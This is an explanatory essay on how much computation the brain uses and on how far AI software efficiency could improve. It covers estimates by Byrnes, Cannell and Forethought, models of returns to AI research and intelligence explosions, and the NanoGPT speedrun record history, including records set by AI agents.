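Learning is also where other researchers think Byrnes has left out the most. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thinks each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, compared with about 1 in Byrnes's estimate. He believes the chemistry that adjusts a synapse involves around ten interacting quantities, which change about 100 times a second. This gives 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain, although he says the figure would be much lower for a brain that only had to use what it already knew.

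Byrnes tests his estimate by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a thought uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token, including the computation needed to learn from it, so GPT-3 seems to do ten times as much thinking per operation. The correct figure, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter, is about 10¹² FLOP per token, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. Equating a token with a thought is also very loose. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the brain uses operations much more efficiently than a language model from 2020.

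### Memory, bandwidth and sparse connections

A graphics card that can do 10¹⁴ FLOP per second may be unable to do the operations a brain needs. Cannell, who thinks that efficient circuits are never compact, raised this objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. The card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Most possible connections between nearby neurons don't exist, so a table of them would be mostly zeros, and the card would waste operations on them. Cannell estimates that the table would need 10¹⁵ entries, ten times the number of synapses, and that the card would have to go through it 100 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

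If the card skips the zeros, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck, because the card has to fetch each synapse's strength from memory every time it uses it. At one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second require 10¹⁴ bytes a second, but an RTX 4090 can fetch only 10¹². Supplying the bandwidth for one brain would therefore take a hundred cards.

The connection strengths also have to be stored. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) calculates that a high-end graphics card from 2021 has enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 cards could hold the network and run about 1,000 copies of it at once, because each strength fetched from memory can be used for every copy. That averages one card per copy, but running even one copy would still take about 1,000 cards.

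Byrnes replies that all of this assumes a program that copies the brain synapse by synapse. If the brain's knowledge fits into 10 gigabytes, an RTX 4090 can read all of it 100 times a second, and people probably use only a small part of their memory for any one thought. But at his looser figure of 100 gigabytes, the knowledge would not fit in the card's memory.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about compression. Cannell's figures are a fair estimate of what it would take to run a copy of the brain's circuit on today's hardware. They don't set a minimum for programs that do the same work in another way, and the least computation a task requires is the amount used by the most efficient program of any kind.

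### Energy efficiency and Landauer's limit

Cannell is best known for arguing that the brain is close to the best that physics allows. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation, and took this as one sign that much better minds are possible. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell replies that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a computer of its size.

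Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies two numbers at up to 8 bits of precision. It represents a number by how many charged particles cross a membrane, and random noise makes small counts unreliable. By his calculation, 8 bits take about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. With at least 10¹⁴ such operations a second, the synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt. He adds about 1 watt for sending signals along the brain's wiring, assuming that a signal loses a minimum amount of energy at every nanometre. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so by his estimates there is little room for improvement.

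*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. It argues that physics doesn't require multiplication to use large numbers of particles, and that the minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with thousands in Cannell's account. It also argues that moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase bits as they go, and agreed that he should state this more carefully.

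It was still unclear whether Cannell was right about conventional computers. A reader offered a prize for checking his claims, and one participant, spxtr, tested the assumption about wiring against an ordinary coaxial cable. spxtr calculated that the cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules Cannell regarded as a lower bound. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, wrote that the model behind the bound was probably invalid.

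Physicists disagree about how efficient the brain's computation is likely to be. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that it is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and points to cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert, by contrast, argues that the brain uses so much of the body's energy that evolution has presumably optimised it heavily (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

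Even if Cannell were entirely right about energy, we would learn little about algorithms. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule, and a perfectly efficient chip can still run a program that uses far more operations than it needs. On a given machine, each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, so a program can save energy only by doing less work or moving less data.

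Energy isn't a serious obstacle for a single human-level system. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Byrnes points out that electricity for an AI that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less than the minimum wage where he lives. The AI would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Whether the brain's algorithm can be improved

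In the same discussion, Cannell argued that the process that optimised the brain's hardware also worked on its wiring and learning rules over the same period. *Brain Efficiency* mostly does not cover software, but *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) explains why he doubts that anyone will suddenly find an algorithm many orders of magnitude better.

Cannell's main evidence is that evolution and engineering have repeatedly arrived at similar designs. Primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains separately. When engineers train artificial networks on photographs, the first layers learn to detect much the same features as the first visual area of the cortex. Cannell thinks that if a far better design existed, evolution or engineers would probably have found it. He also points out that people recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second. A neuron needs about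 10 milliseconds to take in a few spikes and pass on a result, so recognition takes roughly ten to a hundred steps. He doubts that any circuit could use many fewer.

A computation that finishes in fewer steps can use more operations. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, a program can check the middle, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons in sequence. A machine that compares all the names at once finishes in one step but makes a million comparisons. The brain's slow cells push it towards the second approach. Yudkowsky argues for this reason that a machine able to do a billion sequential steps per second could think with fewer operations in total. Cannell replies that a chip working through one step at a time leaves nearly all of its transistors idle. Those idle transistors are a good reason to prefer parallel programs when speed matters, but they don't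 show that parallel programs use the fewest operations.

For some tasks the brain is extremely wasteful. A person might take five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, though much of this goes to other things, such as seeing the paper. A program needs about a hundred simple multiplications and some additions. Cannell accepts that the brain is inefficient at arithmetic, and limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He also accepts that a small network can beat people at Go, because the game is so simple that most of a human brain is wasted on it.

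The room for improvement therefore depends on whether the work people want from AI is more like vision or more like arithmetic. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision, but people have done science for only a few thousand years at most, with brains that evolved for other purposes. This suggests the brain's way of doing science could be far from the best. But science may depend heavily on the general ability to learn from experience, which evolution has been improving for as long as it has been improving vision.

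Critics in the comments on DaemonicSigil's post said that Cannell had no complete argument about general reasoning, only evidence about vision and the success of today's neural networks. Cannell called his case for the brain's software "softer and less quantitative" than his case for its hardware. The similarity between evolved and artificial networks is evidence that neural networks are a good approach, but it is weak evidence about how efficient they can become, because two networks can learn the same features using very different amounts of computation. Since 2012, people have reduced the computation needed to train image classifiers by a factor of at least 44 while still using neural networks.

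### Evolution's share of the work

The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP counts only computation after birth, when a brain already has its layout, its learning rules and some instincts. Evolution took more than half a billion years to produce these. If the computation behind that process counts as part of the brain's training, the brain no longer looks efficient. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than one lifetime.

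The least computation that a task needs doesn't include the computation used to find the best program for it. Hernandez and Brown's comparison of image classifiers likewise leaves out the failed experiments that led to better classifiers. Evolution's computation would count toward the brain's total only if evolution had given every child a large store of knowledge that a program would have to learn for itself.

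The genome is too small to hold most of what a person learns. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 6% of the 10¹¹ bits that Byrnes thinks a person learns. Much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A programmer who knew the useful part could write it directly into a program, using little memory and almost no computation. Byrnes also says in *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain has evolved little since humans split from chimpanzees, and that people with this same brain design invented farming, science and computers. He takes this as a sign that the algorithm behind human intelligence is fairly simple.

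A simple algorithm can still be very hard to find, so the effort the search takes does affect how soon anyone will get near the minimum. Cotra's figure probably overstates that effort by a lot. Evolution relied on random mutations and usually selected for traits other than intelligence, while researchers can reason about designs, test them on small models and study the brain itself. Cannell thinks researchers have already rediscovered much of what evolution found. Byrnes thinks the most important part is still missing after decades of work. If he is right, the brain shows that a more efficient way to learn exists, but nobody yet knows what it is.

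## Estimates that put the software limit many orders of magnitude away

Researchers can also use the brain to estimate how far software could improve. They estimate how much less efficiently AI systems learn than people do, then how far people are from the best possible learner, and add the two distances. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used this method in 2025 to produce Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. If they are right, software has a limit but could improve at least a millionfold before reaching it.

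### How the estimate adds up

The calculation starts from the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Forethought assumes that developers will train this system with 10²⁸ FLOP and that it will then do as much useful work per operation as a researcher's brain. A person learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the system's training would be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. Both numbers are uncertain, so the paper uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude. It then lists seven ways a program could learn more efficiently than a person.

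| Source of improvement | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From the first automated researchers to human learning | 100 to 1,000,000 | 2 to 6 |
| More data for a learner of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Going beyond the variation between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
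| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| **All seven gains beyond human learning** | 7,000 to 9 × 10¹³ | 4 to 14 |
| **The same after trimming** | | 4 to 10 |
| **Total from the first automated researchers** | | 6 to 16 |

The figure for relevance reflects that even a dedicated researcher studies for at most eight hours a day and has also spent time on poetry and history. Better data could mean material as clear as the best teachers produce, or demonstrations by AI systems that are already better than any person. The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and synapses that respond only to nearby activity. For human variation, Forethought estimates that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is equivalent to a gain of about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points corresponds to a factor of 10 in computation. Better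 learning rules could be far more complicated than anything that fits in a genome. Coordination would improve if copies of an AI exchanged internal states instead of talking.

Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range from 14 to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and they may have counted some gains twice. They expect about three orders of magnitude of progress before the first automated researchers exist, which puts the limit 9 to 19 orders of magnitude beyond the software of 2025.

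Even the bottom of the range would be a very large change. Forethought cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase in effective compute could give a developer 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each of which would think four times as fast and be significantly more capable.

### Applying a language-model scaling law to brains

The largest of the seven factors rests on an analogy between the brain and a language model. Forethought treats each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and each second of a 30-year life as one data point. That makes about 10⁹ data points, or one for every 100,000 synapses, compared with the usual 20 tokens per parameter for a language model. If the Chinchilla scaling law applied to brains, a smaller learner with more data could match a person's performance with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation. Tamay Besiroglu,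 who did the calculation for the paper, got 4.5.

With the formula's original constants, the most efficient model that matches the brain has about 250 million parameters and learns from about 8 billion data points. This model would be a sixth of the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. No language model that small can do what a person can, so the formula can't be literally right about brains.

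The result also depends heavily on counting one data point per second. A second of sight and sound surely contains more than a word does. If the brain's lifetime computation stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, the saving falls from nearly five orders of magnitude to about three at ten data points per second, and to little more than one at a hundred.

Forethought acknowledges that the brain may have a completely different ideal balance between size and data, but still finds it very plausible that people have too little data for their brains, because no animal can spend thousands of years learning. This is a good reason to think the factor is greater than 1, but we can't tell from it whether the factor is 10 or 100,000.

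A better-balanced learner would also need the extra data. By the same formula, the best use of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 4 trillion data points, or nearly 130,000 years of experience at one data point per second. Developers already have that much text, but they have far less data on running a laboratory or managing a research project. For those skills, the gain depends on whether AI systems can generate useful practice for themselves.

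### Gains that overlap or may not combine

The four factors that concern the learner rather than its data (physical constraints, human variation, learning rules and coordination) total 2 to 5.5 orders of magnitude, while the three data factors account for up to 8.5. Including the data factors is legitimate because better data count as better software, but the smaller figure is the relevant one for how much a learning algorithm can improve. Coordination may not matter either for a single program working on a single task.

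Some of the factors also overlap. A well-written textbook is both more relevant and of higher quality than ordinary experience. A learning rule that adjusts every connection at once removes one of the brain's physical constraints and is also a better learning rule. Some people are presumably cleverer than others partly because their brains learn differently.

Adding the distance from AI to the brain to the distance from the brain to the limit raises a harder problem. Artificial networks already escape several of the brain's constraints. They can use the same parameters in many places, and their training adjusts all their connections together. Yet Forethought estimates that the first automated researchers will still learn 100 to a million times less efficiently than people. The brain must therefore have a large advantage that outweighs these constraints, and adding the two distances assumes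 that one program can combine this advantage with everything computers already do better.

That may be possible, but it is hard to check while nobody knows what the brain's advantage is. If people learn quickly from few examples partly because they have so many synapses for each piece of experience, then the imbalance counted as a defect in the calculation helps make the brain efficient. Correcting it would then lose some of the benefit.

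The extremes of the range are also less likely than they look, since they require all seven guesses to be at the bottom of their ranges or all seven at the top. If each factor were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the errors were independent, there would be a 90% chance that the seven together came to between about 6.5 and 11 orders of magnitude. The midpoint would be about 9, two orders of magnitude above the midpoint of the trimmed range. But the errors probably aren't independent, because the same few people made all the guesses.

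### Why the same figure cannot apply downwards

The total is an upward limit, and reading it as a downward one gives impossible results. Sixteen orders of magnitude below 10²⁸ FLOP is 10¹² FLOP, which a gaming card performs in about a hundredth of a second. A learner needs roughly 170 billion tokens to match what a person knows, so 10¹² FLOP would allow about six operations per token.

A more realistic lower figure is 5 × 10²² FLOP, which a hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters would use to read those tokens once. That is 5.3 orders of magnitude less than 10²⁸. It isn't a firm minimum, since cleverer methods might need fewer operations per token, but it suggests that the room to reduce compute is nearer the bottom of the 6-to-16 range than the top.

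### Returns that fall as the limit approaches

The growth equations economists use to model research have no built-in ceiling. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a by-product of their simple form, and that slightly more flexible equations can easily produce growth that levels off.

Forethought adds a ceiling through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research effort, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With the paper's median values, the time T that one doubling takes determines the time for the next:

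$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,0.3\,(1/r-1)}$$

Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 15% more if r is 0.6. The model lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit, where no amount of research can improve the software.

Progress therefore starts to slow long before software reaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way there. The table shows how many orders of magnitude of improvement come before that point.

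| Returns at the start | Limit 6 orders away | Limit 11 orders away | Limit 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (the median) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 (the highest) | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use estimates from three fields of AI research that put r at about 1.4 on average. They calculate that if r stayed there and nothing else slowed progress, software progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That would take between 2.5 and 3 orders of magnitude of improvement, well short of even the nearest of these limits. But if r fell steadily to zero at the limit, as in Forethought's model, progress would never become ten times faster. It would peak at about 2 times its starting speed with a limit 6 orders of magnitude away, 5 times with a limit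 11 away, and 9 times with a limit 16 away.

A nearer limit also lowers the starting value of r. Forethought estimates r at 1.7 for 2025 software. It then assumes that the limit is about 10 orders of magnitude away and subtracts 0.17 for each of the three orders of progress it expects by 2030, which gives its median of about 1.2. If it had put the limit only 6 orders away, the same steps would have given 0.85, and progress would slow from the day AI took over the research.

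Nobody has evidence that returns fall in a straight line like this. Davidson and Houlden say the assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains require huge experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. Ord suggests using the equation for a population that outgrows its food supply, in which growth is still at 99% of its full rate when the population is a hundredth of its maximum size, and at 90% when it is a tenth. By contrast, in Forethought's model with a limit 11 orders of magnitude away and r starting at 1.2, each doubling takes more than five times as long as the one before once software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

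Some of the paper's results depend on the limit more than others. It finds a 60% chance that AI research without human labour would compress at least three years of progress into one, where a year of progress means a tenfold rise in effective compute. This result comes mostly from the initial speed-up. In the median case, software progress becomes eight times faster as soon as AI takes over the research. Since software has supplied about half of recent progress, this alone gives four years of progress in one, and even the nearest limit would allow six.

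The chance of compressing at least ten years of progress into one is about 20%. The limit matters a great deal here, because ten years of progress needs ten orders of magnitude of room, and 40% of the paper's range for the limit falls short of that. Thirty years in one would take 30 orders of magnitude, and according to the paper, that is out of reach without a fundamentally different kind of AI.

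### Other estimates

Davidson made a similar estimate a few months earlier with Hadshar and MacAskill. They put the room for better software at about 13 orders of magnitude, the midpoint of a range from 9 to 17. This isn't independent support for the later estimate, because 4 to 12 of those orders come from an earlier version of the same list of gains beyond human learning. The other 5 come from the gap between the compute in a lifetime of human learning and the 10²⁹ FLOP they expected OpenAI to use to train GPT-6. OpenAI has since released a model with that name, but the largest known training run by any company used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting from that figure would reduce the gap to 2.7 orders and the midpoint to about 11.

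The lowest figure in the debate is less than one order of magnitude. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave it in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), and it answers a different question. They ask how long AI can speed up its own development before it runs short of computing power for experiments. Their answer depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research output R is

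$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where L is the amount of thinking and C the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple. Erdil and Barnett take σ = 0.7 from a study of labour and machinery in American factories. Ten times as much thinking then raises research output 2.4 times, a thousand times as much raises it 4.5 times, and no amount can raise it more than about 5 times. Forethought assumes σ = 1, in which case a thousand times as much thinking raises output 32 times and there is no maximum.

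Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research and that their evidence is poor. Part of that evidence is that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and may get better at it.

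Erdil and Barnett's argument is compatible with a very distant limit. If they are right, better algorithms would arrive slowly, but the best possible algorithm would be just as good. Research would still produce improvements even if its output stopped growing, and more chips would allow more experiments. A developer could eventually reach an improvement of ten orders of magnitude.

Many forecasts include no limit on software efficiency. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how two earlier models, one by Davidson and one by Epoch AI, use the economists' growth equation to turn research effort into software efficiency. The same group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, does imply a minimum distance to the limit. By Forethought's very rough conversion, the scenario's median forecast is that about ten years of AI progress happen in 13 months once AI is superhuman at coding. At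 one order of magnitude a year, that requires at least ten orders of magnitude of improvement. If the limit were six orders away, the scenario would stall a little over halfway through.

The papers from 2026 are more cautious about numbers. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, state that r must eventually fall below 1 but call the distance to the limit uncertain. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would take roughly 13 to 34 years. Genewein and colleagues consider it just as possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

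Ord explains how both could be true. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program that uses the same amount of computation, and a shortage of training data could stop progress before neural networks reach even their own limit. AI could then stall well below the limit that Forethought tries to estimate, and stay there until someone found a different kind of program.

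*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. In the paper's model, whichever has the lower returns sets the long-run acceleration. If the returns to efficiency research are 1 or less, there is no explosion, however fast AI learns to do new tasks. A nearby limit on efficiency could therefore end the acceleration even if the limit on capability were very far away. Forethought combines the two in a single number, so this result can't appear in its model.

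### Whether the range should be wider

Several readers told Davidson that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude was too narrow a range. One asked why better learning rules should be worth 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, given that the known laws of physics rule out neither. Davidson replied that this item stood for all the improvements nobody had listed, which made it especially ungrounded. He had estimated the gains beyond human learning by asking various people to guess how large each might be and having others review the answers. He agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and thought a week of research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

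He did not accept that the paper has no evidence about the limit, partly because ten orders of magnitude is far more than anyone has measured in machine learning. The paper's largest well-supported gain is a hundredfold fall, over three years, in the computation needed to match GPT-2. Another reader pointed out that this is a downward measurement, so it provides little evidence about how far software can improve upwards. Davidson conceded that this weakens the case against a high limit.

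The same reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so improvements on this scale have happened before. Davidson replied that early transistors were far worse than anything evolution had produced, and that far surpassing the brain may be harder than matching it. He estimated that ordinary chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching Landauer's limit.

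Davidson also reran the simulation after raising the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of fifteen years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. He called the wider range reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

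## Whether endless combinations add up to endless gains

Forethought assumes a ceiling on software, while Romer and Jones argue that recipes will never run out. Both can be right, because infinitely many improvements can add up to a finite gain. Whether they do depends on how quickly successive improvements shrink.

### Two endless series of improvements

Suppose the k-th idea multiplies a program's efficiency by 1 + 1/k². The first idea doubles it, the second adds 25%, the third 11% and the tenth 1%. Ten ideas make the program 3.34 times as efficient, a hundred make it 3.64 times as efficient, and infinitely many give

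$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1+\frac{1}{k^2}\right)=\frac{\sinh \pi}{\pi}\approx 3.68$$

Researchers in this field would never run out of ideas, and each idea would improve the program, but all of them together would never make it four times as efficient.

Now suppose the k-th idea multiplies efficiency by 1 + 1/k. These gains also shrink towards zero, but more slowly. The factors are 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so n ideas together multiply efficiency by n + 1, which grows without limit as ideas are added.

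In general, if the k-th idea adds a fraction aₖ, the total gain is finite exactly when the sum of all the aₖ is finite. The series 1/k is at the border. If the k-th idea adds 1/k^1.1 instead, the total gain is limited to a factor of about 24,000. Reaching half of that takes about 400 billion ideas, and the first thousand give a factor of only about 160. Researchers in such a field would have no practical way to tell that a limit existed.

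If ideas arrive at a constant rate, even the series without a limit is much slower than exponential growth, because each doubling of efficiency takes as many new ideas as came before it. Recombination could supply this growing number of ideas and so speed up progress, but the size of the gains determines whether the total has a limit.

### Jones's theorem with a best possible recipe

The theorem about records that Jones proved also holds for a pool with a maximum, such as a uniform distribution. If recipes are spread evenly between a quality of 0 and a quality of 1, the chance that a new one beats the record Z is 1 − Z. According to the theorem, this chance times the number of recipes settles near 1. With 2^N recipes, the distance to the ceiling is therefore

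$$1 - Z \approx 2^{-N}$$

With ten ingredients, the best recipe is within about a thousandth of the ceiling, and with twenty it is within about a millionth. Drawing one recipe at a time would take a million draws to get that close. Combining ingredients gets researchers near the ceiling much sooner but doesn't raise it, so going from ten ingredients to twenty improves the best recipe by only 0.1%. Jones's condition for steady exponential growth comes from a separate theorem, which assumes an unbounded pool.

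Assuming an even spread of quality is probably too generous, since excellent recipes may be very rare. If the chance that a recipe beats quality x is (1 − x)^c, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as 2^(−N/c), where N is the number of ingredients. With c = 100, it takes a hundred new ingredients to halve the distance. Progress could then continue for a very long time, even though quality has a ceiling.

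### Why a fixed task has a ceiling

Any program has to read the parts of its input that affect the answer and write the answer. Adding up a million numbers takes at least 999,999 additions, because a program that skipped one of the numbers would give the same total even if that number changed. If today's program needs C operations and the minimum is F, all future improvements together can't multiply efficiency by more than C/F.

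The number of improvements is also finite. Operations come in whole numbers, so each improvement has to save at least one. A program that takes a million operations can be improved at most a million times. People could still have new ideas after that, but those ideas wouldn't make the program more efficient.

Performance on a fixed machine has a ceiling too, because the machine can hold only finitely many programs.

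### Replies to the argument for a ceiling

One reply is that new ingredients change the pool. Nobody could have made a smartphone before telephones, radio and semiconductors existed, so the best recipe available in 1850 is a poor guide to the best one available today. Jones answers that the pool of all possible technologies was the same in 1850, but that people have to discover them in a certain order because new ideas become ingredients for later ones.

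On a fixed machine, the pool is the set of all programs that fit in its memory. A new ingredient can help people find better programs in that set, but it can't add programs to it. The reply still shows that a plateau may be temporary, because people may have reached the limit of the ingredients they know while still being far from the limit of the machine.

Another reply is that the ceiling is too far away to matter, as it would be in the series with 1/k^1.1. This could be true for a fixed task, but the number of possible combinations is not evidence for it. Supporting the claim requires an estimate of how far away the ceiling is, such as Forethought's.

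People can also find new tasks. Even if nobody could improve the light bulb further, inventors could still find more uses for it. An economy can keep growing this way after each of its products has reached its limit. This is a good reply to predictions that economic growth will end, but it doesn't apply when the task is fixed.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with a fixed task and fixed hardware. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a set of web text is at most 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes in May 2024.

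*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules. Contestants may not change the training text or the test text. If they change how the model learns, they must repeat the run enough times to show that it meets the target on average. Since early 2025, they also may not use extra compiler settings, which save a few seconds of training but can add more than half an hour of preparation. The rules allow anything else.

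The table groups the records so that, after the first row, the number of records roughly doubles in each row until the last.

| Records | Period | Time at start (seconds) | Time at end (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | May to October 2024 | 2,700 | 912 | 3.0 times |
| 5 to 10 | October to November 2024 | 912 | 468 | 1.9 times |
| 10 to 20 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 468 | 180 | 2.6 times |
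| 20 to 40 | January to October 2025 | 180 | 141 | 1.3 times |
| 40 to 81 | October 2025 to May 2026 | 141 | 82 | 1.7 times |
| After 81 | May to October 2026 | 82 | 6.7 | 12 times |

Training became about 400 times faster in 29 months. If the gains followed the 1/k series, each doubling of the number of records would roughly double the speed. If they followed the 1/k² series, going from 40 records to 80 would increase the speed by only about 1%. The actual speed-ups are irregular, but they are much closer to the 1/k series.

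The gains per record shrank at first. The first 19 improvements cut the time by an average of 13% each, and the next 60 or so by about 1.3% each. But the gains stopped shrinking within that second group, where records 42 to 81 cut the time by about the same average percentage per record as records 22 to 41.

The early gains were large partly because contestants could use techniques others had already published. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by where the main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a new invention, the optimizer Muon (a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training), which developers later used for much larger models. About a third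 of the later records were based on new inventions. The slowdown in early 2025 therefore looks more like the end of catching up with published work than a sign that the best possible program was near.

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* wrote that the contest had seemed saturated. But the post lists 16 changes that brought the time down again, each saving an estimated 4 seconds or less.

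By May 2026 the recipe again seemed hard to improve. A student team at Yale tried dozens of changes, most of which made the result worse (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). For example, the team let the model adjust how sharply each part of its attention mechanism focused on particular words, but within 200 training steps every setting had returned to about its original value.

The change that worked added something new. Attention gives each token information from other tokens, but also some from the token itself, which the network already has. The team let the network learn how much of this repeated information to subtract. The change took about 15 lines of code and 36 extra parameters, and it saved 0.6 seconds. The team's explanation is that a replacement has to beat a part that other people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to help.

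A much larger addition followed in October 2026, when *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, or by 83%. No earlier record had cut it by more than about a third. The method looks up information about n-grams, which are runs of n tokens, to give the network hints about the next token. This presumably saves the network from learning many common phrases itself.

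Brunborg's record supports the case for recombination. Shannon used counts of short sequences to model English in 1948, and an earlier speedrun record had added information about pairs of tokens. The ingredients had long been available, but it took more than 80 records for anyone to find a combination this good. A long run of small gains is therefore weak evidence that only small gains remain.

The improvements up to spring 2026 came mostly from better algorithms rather than fuller use of the chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that nearly all of the time saved came from using fewer FLOP, and that everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. It averages the roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2, which gives an improvement of 1.6 times a year. Counting from GPT-2 measures the field's pace more fairly than using the contest's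 own dates, because the early records used years of published research. On the same basis, the 6.7-second record raises the pace to about 2.4 times a year, measured in training time.

According to the same analysis, the speedrun will eventually reach a limit, but efficiency could first improve by several more orders of magnitude. The time needed to read the input sets only a loose lower limit on training time. The 2025 records used about 0.73 billion tokens, which take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Eight H100s can read that much from their memory in about 50 millionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the current record. The minimum training time must be longer, since the model also has to learn from the text, but nobody knows how much longer.

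### What AI agents have contributed

AI agents could test far more combinations than people can, but in 2025 they were still poor at this work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next, for each of 19 records. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to agents working with people. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, though it found them similar to recent human contributions. One agent found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, an error people had missed for months. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that the company's automated research system had also set a speedrun record.

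The company Prime Intellect has tested agents on a related contest to find a better optimizer, which counts training steps instead of seconds. In May 2026 its agents set a record of 2,930 steps, down from 2,990. Prime Intellect found that the agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

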